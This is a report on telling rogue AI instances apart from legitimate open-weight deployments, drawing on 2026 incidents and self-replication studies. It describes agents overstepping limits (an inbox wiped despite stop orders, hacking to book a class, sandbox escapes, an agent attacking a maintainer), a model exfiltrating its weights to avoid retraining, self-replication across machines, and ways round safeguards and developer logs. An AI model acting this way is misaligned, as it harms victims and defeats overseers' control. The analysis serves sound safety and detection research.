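# Telling rogue AI instances apart from legitimate deployments of open-weight models

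## What makes an AI instance rogue rather than legitimate?

A rogue AI instance is a running copy of an AI model that acts autonomously while no person or organisation effectively controls it, or that acts against the limits its operator set. In a legitimate deployment, someone with a right to use the machine runs a model for a lawful purpose and keeps control of it. The two are fairly easy to tell apart when a company keeps its model on its own guarded servers, because there are few innocent explanations if a copy is found anywhere else. They are harder to tell apart when anyone may download the model, because a rogue copy and many lawful copies can consist of the same files, running under the same software on the same kind of hardware.

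### From a downloaded file to an agent

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what it produces from a given input. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, and other people can use the model only by sending requests to a service run by the developer or a partner. Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, turns text into more text. Inference alone cannot send an email or rent a server.

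An agent can take actions because a second program, the harness, carries out the actions specified in the model's output. For example, a bookkeeper might rent a server, download an open-weight model onto it, install a free harness such as OpenClaw, and connect the harness to a mailbox. The bookkeeper then instructs it to find the unpaid invoices every morning and draft reminders. The harness passes this instruction to the model with a list of the available tools. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished. The agent is autonomous in the sense that nobody approves the individual steps.

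*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, divides an agent into similar parts: the hardware, the model with the software that orchestrates it, a memory, and the interfaces (including means of payment) through which it affects anything outside itself. The study also distinguishes between agents hosted in a company's cloud account, inside someone else's online software, partly on a local machine and partly on a remote one, and entirely on hardware the user keeps.

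An instance is one running copy of a model together with its harness. If a hundred bookkeepers each set up the same model and harness, there are a hundred instances of that model. Each instance has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it, can stop it and is accountable for it. An operator need not have made the model, written the harness or bought the computer. The bookkeepers are operators even though they did none of these.

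### Three questions inside one word

People who call an agent "rogue" may be complaining about any of three things, and an agent can deserve one complaint without the others.

People who call an AI instance rogue may mean that its operator has no right to use the machine it runs on. Someone who owns the computer has that right, and so does someone who rents it or has the owner's permission, within the owner's terms. Someone who pays for a cloud server with a stolen card does not.

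Calling an AI instance rogue may mean that nobody is in control of it, so that no one could and would stop it if it went beyond what they wanted. An instance is rogue in this sense if the person running it has lost the password needed to stop it, or never checks what it is doing.

People who call an AI instance rogue may also mean that its purpose is unlawful. This depends on the operator's aim rather than the agent's individual acts, so an agent that breaks the law while pursuing a lawful aim would not be rogue in this sense. The answer can also vary by country, since an intelligence service may break into a foreign ministry legally under its own country's laws.

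A legitimate deployment must be under its operator's control, serve a lawful purpose, and run only on computers it has permission to use. Whether an instance is rogue depends on control, including whether it keeps to its operator's limits. A wide range of instances are therefore neither rogue nor legitimate, because someone controls them but uses them for a crime or runs them on a computer without permission. The distinction matters in practice because investigators can look for the criminal who controls an agent, and that criminal can switch it off. With an uncontrolled agent, there may be nobody to arrest or persuade, so responders can only work on the machines and accounts it uses.

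### The attack on Taiwan

A campaign against Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 shows how easily these questions are confused. The Israeli security firm Dream reconstructed it from a 160-megabyte online archive containing 1,395 of the attackers' files. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), the operation ran for four days at the start of the month, with as many as eight agents working in parallel. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers then extended the campaign to the nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies and several government suppliers. The system ranked possible lines of attack and reordered them as evidence came in. When one technique failed, it had another agent search the internet for an alternative.

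The agents ran on Hermes and OpenClaw, two harnesses that anyone can download and that nobody designed for attack. Dream could not determine which model drove them. The case is therefore evidence about free harnesses but provides little evidence about open-weight models, since a free harness can also send its requests to a closed model. The operators got round the model's safeguards by presenting the intrusion as an authorised penetration test, a break-in that a system's owner commissions to find its weak points.

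The people closest to the evidence say humans were still involved in the hacking campaign against Taiwan, though some coverage suggests nobody was in control. CyberScoop reported that Dream's own researchers noted the "autonomous" campaign still required significant human work. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) quotes a statement in which Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described a hybrid of manual operations and attacks assisted by agents such as OpenClaw. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the code security company Semgrep, said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* that "There's still a human in there somewhere", since somebody had to choose whom to attack. The newsletter AI Central, however, grouped the attack with several incidents in which AI companies' models had got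 out of test environments, and wrote that in each case the models expanded their operations "without human direction".

The two accounts differ on timing. Dream dates the attack to early July, but Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that official alerts began only on 20 July, so the ministry may be describing a longer period of activity than Dream saw. It is also uncertain who was responsible. Dream inferred a probable link to China because the operators' internal communications were in Simplified Chinese, but it did not name a group, and the ministry did not name a country. In both accounts, however, people directed the agents. The agents were free to choose techniques, but the operators chose the victims and, so far as anyone knows, could have stopped the attack. This makes the case human-directed misuse, which is unlawful but not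 rogue. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, usefully lists the developers of Hermes and OpenClaw separately from the hackers who deployed them.

Other campaigns of 2026 follow the same pattern. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* describes a hacker-controlled server where the security firm Hunt.io found stolen credentials and attack scripts alongside the agent's logs. *BOSSAI*, published in November by the security firm Acronis, traces twelve attack agents aimed at organisations in eleven countries to a single operator. One person running twelve agents presumably supervises them only lightly, and as supervision decreases, control at some point becomes nominal. Neither report shows that the operators had reached that point.

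### Seven cases

The table applies the questions to seven kinds of instance, of which the Taiwan operation is one.

| Case | Right to the machine | Someone who can and would stop it | Lawful purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legitimate, while it keeps to its limits |
| Employee's unapproved agent | Doubtful | Yes, the employee | Yes | Unapproved |
| Criminal's supervised agent | Varies | Yes, the criminal | No | Unlawful |
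| Agent its owner has forgotten | Yes, while the owner pays | Could, but probably would not | Yes, at the start | Disputed |
| Agent launched to run without control | Often yes | No | Varies | Rogue |
| Copy on a hijacked machine | No | Depends on who put it there | Usually no | Unlawful; rogue if nobody directs it |
| Copy of stolen closed weights | Varies | Depends on who runs it | Varies | Unlawful; rogue if nobody directs it |

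An employee who installs an agent on an office laptop without asking has a lawful aim and can shut the agent down, but lacks the employer's consent. Employers have reason to care. The Lowy Institute notes that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warned users against giving OpenClaw unrestricted access to sensitive data and advised organisations to review its use in core production and financial systems. A security team that finds an agent installed this way will probably treat it as an intruder at first, but a conversation with the employee will usually settle the matter.

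A forgotten agent is the hardest to classify. Suppose the bookkeeper changes jobs and leaves the server running. The rent is still charged to a card each month, the mailbox still receives invoices, and the agent still drafts reminders that no one reads. The agent is arguably under control, because a single message to the bookkeeper would end it and it has done nothing beyond its instructions. But nobody is exercising that control, so it arguably doesn't count, since nobody would notice if the agent started to do harm. The most sensible test seems to be whether some ordinary event, such as a bill or a complaint, would bring the owner back in time. The answer will differ between abandoned agents, and it may change as the owner becomes less involved. Bollinger and colleagues found that even active operators review outputs less critically and lose track of what their agents have done as the agents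 prove useful.

People targeted by an AI agent can rarely tell whether its owner ordered the attack, was not paying attention or had vanished. When a volunteer who maintains the plotting library matplotlib rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent, the agent researched his online presence and published a post accusing him of insecurity and gatekeeping. All three situations would have looked the same to him. MIT Technology Review reported the episode and cited experts who say that no infrastructure exists for tracing such agents back to their owners. Proposals for agent identity credentials aim to fill this gap.

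An agent can be rogue even if its owner deliberately launched it to run without control. For example, someone might pay a year's rent on a server, give an agent a cryptocurrency wallet, tell it to keep itself running by selling small services, and then destroy the login details. The server is legitimately rented, the services may be lawful, and the agent is doing what its launcher told it to do. It is still rogue, because no operator can correct or stop it once the login details are gone. The hosting company could still shut down the server, so "rogue" does not mean unstoppable. But the host did not choose the agent's task, is not responsible for it, and very likely does not know the agent is there.

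A copy running on a hijacked machine has no right to use that machine. If the hijacker controls it remotely, it is a criminal's agent. If it copied itself there with no one directing it, it is rogue. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a less clear case, in which a developer had authorised the coding assistant Cline to act on the developer's behalf. Cline was compromised and passed that authority to another agent, which the developer had never evaluated, configured or agreed to. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it has real authority and ends up using it for someone who has none. In such a case, the machine's owner is present and able to intervene, but has no reason to suspect that they need to.

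The three questions leave out the right to the model itself, which becomes an issue when closed weights are stolen. If a thief runs the copy on their own computer and watches it closely, the copy is unlawful but not rogue. A model that copied its own weights off the developer's servers with nobody directing it would be rogue from the start. In both cases, the presence of the weights outside the developer's premises proves that something is wrong. With open weights, the right to the model is rarely in question, so their location doesn't provide that proof.

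### When a lawful operator's agent oversteps

Private assistants are legitimate only while they keep to their limits, and in 2026 several did not. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenClaw wiped the inbox of Meta's director of AI alignment despite repeated commands to stop. Its machine, owner and purpose were all legitimate, but it was rogue for as long as it ignored the commands, because it was acting against its operator's limits. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a less clear case, in which an Australian man asked his assistant to book a place in a sold-out fitness class and it used hacking to get one. He had not forbidden hacking, but it seems reasonable to treat that limit as implied, since people who ask for a booking don't list the crimes to avoid.

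*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes between an AI system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and its permissions, which are the authorisations to use its capabilities through those affordances. The assistant's affordances included an internet connection and a booking site with a security flaw, and it had permission to make a booking. An AI system oversteps when it does something that its affordances make possible but its permissions don't cover, and it can do this without escaping.

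The best-counted example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory that tests advanced models. It ran 122 trials with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to Scientific American, it identified 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, in 10 of the runs (about 8 per cent). Seventeen came from runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents contacted real people with malicious files and left behind accounts that later agents could reuse. None broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which testers run a program. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said it discovered the activity "on investigation", which suggests that it learned of at least some of it afterwards. Even an operator that is fully able to stop an agent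 may therefore not know that it has reason to.

Commentators disagree about whether such events should be called "rogue". In the same month, two OpenAI models escaped a sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, to look for information that would help them complete the test. Oli Buckley, a cyber security expert at Loughborough University, rejects the label in the university's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*. Fortune quotes a speaker who said of a similar incident at Anthropic that the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". But Haggstrom addresses such denials in *Going rogue* and calls the OpenAI incident the clearest warning shot so far.

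Much of this disagreement is about motive. If "rogue" implies that a machine has turned against its makers, an agent that cheats to finish its assigned test does not qualify. A definition based on control does not depend on motive. Under that definition, OpenAI's models were rogue because they crossed a boundary their operator had set, even though they were pursuing their assigned task. An agent's goal helps explain why it overstepped, but does not make the action authorized.

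### How other definitions divide the cases

Published definitions differ on these points. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering, notes that researchers use "loss of control" to mean many different things.

The security industry uses the term "rogue AI" most broadly. The security company Trend Micro defines it as AI that acts against the interests of its creators, its users or humanity in general. Trend Micro's *Understanding the emerging risks in AI security to prevent misuse* divides it into malicious systems that attackers deploy, subverted systems that attackers have turned to their own ends, and accidental cases that arise from human error or technical limits. By this definition, the agents in the Taiwan attack were rogue. The definition works for a defender who wants to block an attack regardless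 of who is behind it, but it is less useful to anyone who has to decide whether there is a person to look for.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is much stricter. It defines loss of control as a state in which a system diverges so far from authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. Because this requires both divergence and a loss of operator control, it excludes the Taiwan agents, which had operators in charge, and most likely the British trials, in which agents diverged but stayed inside their sandboxes. Oddly, it might also exclude the agent launched to run without control, even if no one can correct it, because an agent whose launcher authorised everything has no constraints to diverge from. Treating the absence of control and the breach of limits as two separate ways of being rogue avoids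 this problem, but it groups an agent that wipes an inbox with an escaped agent that can sustain itself.

The severity of potential harm can also separate rogue instances from legitimate ones. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Bengio focuses on systems that could cause catastrophic harm by acting in the world with no human checking their actions. That focus makes sense for deciding what to fear most, but it would leave a forgotten invoice agent unclassified.

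Bollinger and colleagues build a separate threat model for each of the two ways of being rogue. In one, an agent escapes its original environment and acquires resources by itself, which they judge to require abilities that current systems had not fully demonstrated. In the other, an institution deploys an agent lawfully and the agent optimises past its intended limits, which requires no new abilities. Their example of the second is a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They wrote in June 2026 that they could not test their methods against a real-world loss of control because none had been confirmed. Whether the events of the following month count as one depends on the definition used.

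### The same computation on either side of the line

Control, purpose and right are not properties of the running program. Two servers with identical contents could each run the same model in the same harness to scan a ministry's network for weaknesses and try the passwords it finds. One operator has a contract with the ministry for a penetration test and the other has none. The instructions on both servers state that the ministry has authorised the work, but this is true of only one, and the contract that makes it true is kept elsewhere. The attackers in the Taiwan case relied on this when they described their intrusion to the model as an authorised test.

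Legitimacy therefore depends on the relation between a computation, a machine and some people, and it can change while the computation stays the same. A scan can lose its authorization when a contract expires, even though it keeps running. An agent that an employee installed without asking can become legitimate when the employer approves it. An invoice agent's status can change when the bookkeeper dies, even though it keeps drafting reminders as before. Complete copies of the server's contents from before and after any of these changes would show no difference that bears on legitimacy.

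Overstepping is a partial exception. Operators often write limits into an agent's instructions, and someone who can read both the instructions and the action log can compare them. In the case of the wiped inbox, the commands to stop went to the agent itself. But this comparison requires access to the log and written limits. If someone launched an agent without forbidding anything and then abandoned it, its log could show no violations.

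## Why does a copy of an open-weight model need no escape?

The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so a copy can run beyond the developer's control without first escaping from the developer's servers. A closed model's weights would have to leave those servers first, and the developer has several chances to notice because the weights are behind access controls and are a very large file to move. A download of open weights looks the same whatever the copy does later.

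News reports often use "escape" for incidents in which the model's weights were not copied elsewhere. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox can act on systems its operator never meant it to touch, but its model usually keeps running on the developer's servers, where the developer can stop it. Anthropic's Mythos model once broke out of a sandbox, but Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that no weights were transferred.

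### The two paths, stage by stage

When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models for autonomous replication in 2025, it split the task into four abilities: obtaining resources such as money and computers, exfiltrating weights, getting a copy to run on new hardware, and keeping it running. Publishing the weights makes exfiltration unnecessary but leaves the other three problems to solve. The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Those models are old now, and the scores are less useful than the division into four abilities.

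The table lists the records and remedies that a defender has at each stage.

| Stage | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Getting at the weights | Access log of a guarded store | Nothing unusual, since access is open to all |
| Moving them | Large outbound transfer from the developer's network | Ordinary download from a public site |
| Finding a machine | Rental account and payment, or traces of a break-in | The same |
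| Running the model | Provider's log of every request, until the weights are out | No log at the developer |
| Cutting off one user | Account ban, until the weights are out | No account with the developer to ban |
| Cutting off everyone | Withdrawal of the model, until the weights are out | Removal from the site, which leaves existing copies running |

The record of the outbound transfer is probably the most useful of these, because the transfer is so large. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that security experts expect moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network to generate a lot of suspicious traffic. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 16 minutes. A developer has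 little reason to send such files from its weight store to strangers.

Downloading the same 119 gigabytes to a rented server is unremarkable, because the files come from a public site and plenty of people rent servers to run models. The site may log the download, but the entry would look like any lawful user's. Air and colleagues list large model transfers as routine in machine-learning work, which is one reason they expect detection to be difficult.

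An open-weight model running on its operator's own machine also leaves no provider logs, because it sends the developer nothing. While a closed model stays on its provider's servers, every request passes through them, so the provider can review an agent's requests and close the account. Some people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which has its own logs, but a copy does not need such a service to work.

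As a related safeguard, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a provider can watch for accounts that collect a lot of refusals. Anyone who holds the weights can remove this training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes how Anthropic did so with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). The released model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, but the modified version refused 6 per cent of them. Z.ai had no way to see Anthropic make this change, and it could not have seen a criminal do the same.

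The bluntest remedy is to withdraw the model. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, a closed US model, came under an export restriction. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, calls this an "effective banning". Such an order can work because only Anthropic and its partners run the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 soon afterward, at first only to subscribers of its coding service. If the model had stayed there, Z.ai could have ended access by closing the service. Once a developer posts the weights, an order can take down the download page but cannot remove the copies people already have, and anyone with a copy can post it again.

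A thief who steals closed weights also avoids most of these controls. The stolen copy sends no requests to the developer, and no ban or withdrawal affects it. But the developer had a chance to stop the theft, and a stolen copy is suspicious wherever it is found, unlike a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

### Palisade's replication experiments

An agent that can download weights freely still has to get access to a machine and get the model running on it. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published tests of both steps in May 2026. In these tests, the agent had to break into a machine that the researchers had chosen.

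In the main set-up, Air and colleagues ran two containers, isolated software environments that behave like separate computers, on a server with GPUs, the chips that run large models. One container held the agent and a set of weights. The other held a small web application with a single planted weakness. The researchers built four such applications, each with a different kind of weakness common in real software. One prompt told the agent to break in, obtain login details and set up a working copy of the model and its harness on the target, and no human intervened after that. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The team ran over 1,000 experiments, varying the wording of the prompt, the weakness and the software around the model.

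The main results, all against the same target application, were as follows.

| Model driving the agent | Weights it installed | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 of 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 25 of 26 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
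| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in 19 per cent of the remaining runs but only 7 per cent of all runs. The 19 per cent is still the better guide to what a determined operator could get, since refusals varied with the wording of the prompt and an operator can remove them altogether. The samples are small. The 95 per cent interval is about 10 to 33 per cent for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and about 22 to 47 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeded in 33 per cent of its runs without refusals, so the smaller model may not be the better replicator. But a model clearly does not need to be large to replicate. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one A100, an older data-centre GPU, while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needed two of the newer H100s.

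The runs failed at different points. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 30 of its 47 runs, but started the second agent, which was supposed to do the copying, in only 15 of those. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control in 28 runs and transferred the weights in 27 of them, but failed to start the model in 11 of those. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after the second agent had started to slow transfers and to agents running out of room for text, and think better harnesses would help. They also cite earlier work by Pan and colleagues, in which an older 32-billion-parameter Qwen model replicated in 70 per cent of attempts when the researchers gave it access to the target. An agent on a rented server is in that easier position, because whoever rented the server already has access to it.

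A separate test used no containers. The team gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The agent broke into a machine in the United States, installed its weights and harness there, and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and that copy did the same to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, with the last copy still working. One completed chain shows that this can happen, but not how often it would. In container tests where the agents had to keep the chain going by themselves, 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy.

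### Downloads that nobody suggested

In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the machine it started on. In a smaller share, it found that the model was publicly available on Hugging Face and downloaded the weights from there, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. Air and colleagues saw these downloads most often with Claude Opus 4.6.

This detail matters for tracing copies. A direct transfer leaves a record of 119 gigabytes moving between two machines, and an investigator who finds one copy can follow that record to the other. If the new machine instead downloads the weights from Hugging Face, the record of the large transfer leads there, and the only traffic between the two machines is a login and some commands, which amount to very little data.

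The agents that did this most often ran on a closed model, Claude Opus 4.6. It had no access to its own weights, so the experiment had it install Qwen's. An agent built on a closed model could therefore leave a working agent on another machine without any exfiltration, as long as some open-weight model was good enough for the job. Whether that would count as the original agent replicating is debatable, since the successor would be a different model with different abilities and habits. Either way, it would not set off the closed model developer's alarm on outbound transfers. The developer would still have a log of the requests the original agent made while setting up its successor, but would need to notice them before the successor was running, because the successor would send the developer no requests.

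Outside experts doubt that the break-ins would work as well outside the tests. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, likened such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less frightening results on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. The researchers concede that their targets had none of the usual defences and kept login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt also gave the agent the target's address. Outside the tests, an agent would have to find servers that were reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it.

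These are strong objections to the idea that AI agents could soon spread from one company's servers to the next by hacking. They are much weaker when a copy runs on a machine that someone owns or rents, because the agent has permission to be there and has no defences to get past.

### TV boxes and other cheap devices

Servers with GPUs are fairly scarce, but household devices are plentiful and often badly protected. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) examines whether a model could run and spread on household devices, and tests the parts of the problem separately. Zhou and Freeman both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

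Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes how researchers tested whether off-brand Android TV boxes can run a capable model. They linked 15 of the boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or roughly a thousand words an hour.

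Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a small model can set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, got inference running on eight of the nine hardware types they tried. Conventional malware generally works only where its author's assumptions about the target hold, so this adaptability is the main thing a model would add.

The last was spreading. The researchers set up eight emulated Android devices on a network and had an agent move from one to the next, installing a model on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers call these results an upper bound because they had left the way into each device unlocked, which made the break-in trivial, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. No other open-weight model in the study completed the whole sequence, according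 to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

GLM-5.2 was not copying itself, however. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for a TV box. According to Tom's Hardware, it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. No open-weight model that can complete the sequence fits on the devices yet. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

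Zhou and Freeman expect the gap to close soon. They project that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one small enough for cheap devices will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. The projection is based on a general index of AI ability, not on replication tests, so it could easily be off by many months in either direction. Saxton's own experiment illustrates how unreliable the smallest models are. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model, a 768-megabyte file, on the small computer that controls the lights at home, and gave it a list of three devices it could operate. The model reported switching on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist.

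Speed is a harder limit. Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the TV boxes, setting up one new copy would take Qwen3.5-9B between 28 and 51 hours, and Gemma4-26B-A4B between 71 and 150. Tom's Hardware calculates that even at the fastest of these speeds, infecting two million devices would take some 6,300 years of agents' work. That is about the size of Kimwolf, a large real botnet (a network of hijacked machines). But the copies would work at the same time, so the spread could take much less time. If their number doubled every two days, it would pass two million in about six weeks without interference, though they would surely run out of vulnerable devices or meet some resistance first.

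The better reason for doubt is that the replicator would gain little computing power. Anthropic estimates that a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, with a combined output equal to roughly 40 H100s. Air and colleagues put the rent of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so anyone could rent the same capacity from a cloud company for $100 to $160 an hour, with much less effort. The botnet's advantage is that it has no single owner who could switch it off.

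### Whether the models would do it unasked

Both studies instructed the models to replicate, so they measure ability rather than inclination. Air and colleagues summarise other research on inclination. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then exfiltrated its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in a control condition. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models they tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although success on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. On this evidence, models sometimes try to copy themselves when researchers construct a situation that favours it, but there is little sign that they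 do so otherwise.

With open weights, a model's own inclinations matter less than they might seem to, because a person who wants an agent to spread, or just to keep itself running, can put that in its instructions and then walk away. In the chain from Canada to India, each copy handed the original prompt to the next, so a single human prompt at the start directed them all. A closed model's provider might notice such an instruction and close the account, but nobody can do that for a copy running on private hardware.

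### What a copy still needs

A copy that has no need to escape still needs a computer with enough memory for its weights and electricity to run it. Once the weights are in place, the model can run offline, but it needs a network connection to act beyond that computer, such as by sending messages, earning money or copying itself to another machine.

The hardware a copy needs depends on the model. At the prices that Air and colleagues give, a server with one A100, enough to run Qwen3.6-27B, costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. Qwen3.6-27B also fits on a high-end consumer graphics card, which replaces the rent with the price of the card and its electricity. The two H100s needed for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B cost about $3,600 to $5,800 a month. Tom's Hardware says that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. The open-weight models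 best able to act on their own are therefore also the hardest to run unnoticed.

A rogue instance may have nobody to pay for all this. Unless an owner has paid in advance, or a card is still being charged after the owner has lost interest, the agent has to find the money itself. The models that UK AISI tested in 2025 could already rent cloud servers, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some companies require and to set up lasting deployments. Both obstacles are the same whether the weights are open or closed. Later models are much more capable, but they still have no passports or bank accounts. In a passage quoted by Cybernews, Anthropic's researchers imagine a model that gets round the problem by scamming people for computing credits.

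An agent on a hijacked machine avoids the rent and the identity check, but it has to break in first. It then depends on a computer whose owner pays for the electricity and can unplug it.

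## How rare would rogue instances be among legitimate ones?

Nobody knows how many instances of open-weight models are running, or how many of them are rogue. The total is certainly large and the number of rogue instances is probably small, which limits any detection method. Even a detector that catches nearly every rogue instance can be wrong about most of the instances it flags, because it examines so many legitimate ones. Statisticians call the share of examined instances that are rogue the base rate.

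### Counting the lawful background

The largest published count comes from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. They looked for servers running Ollama, a free program that runs open-weight models on a user's own hardware and answers requests from other software. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes 293 days of scanning, which produced 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. The scans recorded each Ollama server that answered, its models and the functions it offered. A little over 30 per cent of the hosts were in China, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026).

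These hosts were not all running at once. About 36 per cent of them appeared exactly once in the scans, while a persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. An investigator who watched all year would therefore have to rule out many more legitimate hosts than one who looked for an afternoon.

About 48 per cent of the hosts, or some 84,000, advertised tool calling, which means that the model can output requests for a harness to carry out. SentinelLABS treats these hosts as able to run code and reach outside systems. That probably overstates what they were doing, because a host can advertise tool calling when no one has connected a harness to it. The figure is better read as the number of hosts that could have supplied the model for an agent.

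The scan also misses an unknown number of machines. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so an outside scan finds it only if someone has changed that setting. If the bookkeeper's server runs both the model and the harness and keeps the default, the count will not include it. Nobody knows what fraction of users change the setting, so there is no sound way to scale the 175,108 up to a total. Bollinger and colleagues warn more generally that agents leave fewer traces visible from outside as they move from the cloud to local machines.

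Later counts are smaller, but they are snapshots, while the 175,108 hosts were counted over most of a year. The lower figures are therefore not evidence that use of Ollama has collapsed. In April 2026, a search described in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found over 25,000 Ollama hosts on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The same query had returned 1,139 in September 2025, though some of the increase probably reflects better indexing. Between 8 and 12 per cent of a sample of 254 European hosts had a model actively running when the researcher checked. The security firm Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026).

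Rapid7's scan found 4,209 servers, or 54.8 per cent, whose lists of models contained signs that a stranger had been there, such as a model loaded from an unfamiliar address. Such signs are too common to be strong evidence of a rogue agent. Many of the strangers are probably people looking for free computing power. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes one such scheme, which the security company Symantec discovered by setting up a decoy AI server. The attackers' agent searched for unprotected models and used them to plan its attacks, at the owners' expense. It could take up to 100,000 actions without approval, but human operators chose its goal.

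Counts of harnesses come closer to counts of agents. OpenClaw's control panel first shipped on 5 January 2026. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys saw two panels exposed to the internet six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. Some of these agents will have used closed models, and the scan missed private panels. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* notes that there are no authoritative public figures for how many deployments are behind Cloudflare, a service that sits between a server and its visitors. Even so, growth was so fast that a January estimate of the base rate would have been badly out of date by April.

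Exposed AI software as a whole grew more slowly. Pogorelec reports that Censys found 44 such products on 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026. The most common was n8n, a tool for automating office workflows, with 113,926 hosts. Most of this is presumably ordinary business software, and anyone searching for rogue agents would have to sort through it.

### Models with the refusals removed

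An investigator could narrow the search to instances running a modified model, from which someone has removed the training to refuse harmful requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) measured how common these models are by searching Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "jailbreak", and found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding one model, from 1,303 accounts. A test of 20 of the models on 50 unsafe prompts suggests that the labels are mostly accurate. The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified ones.

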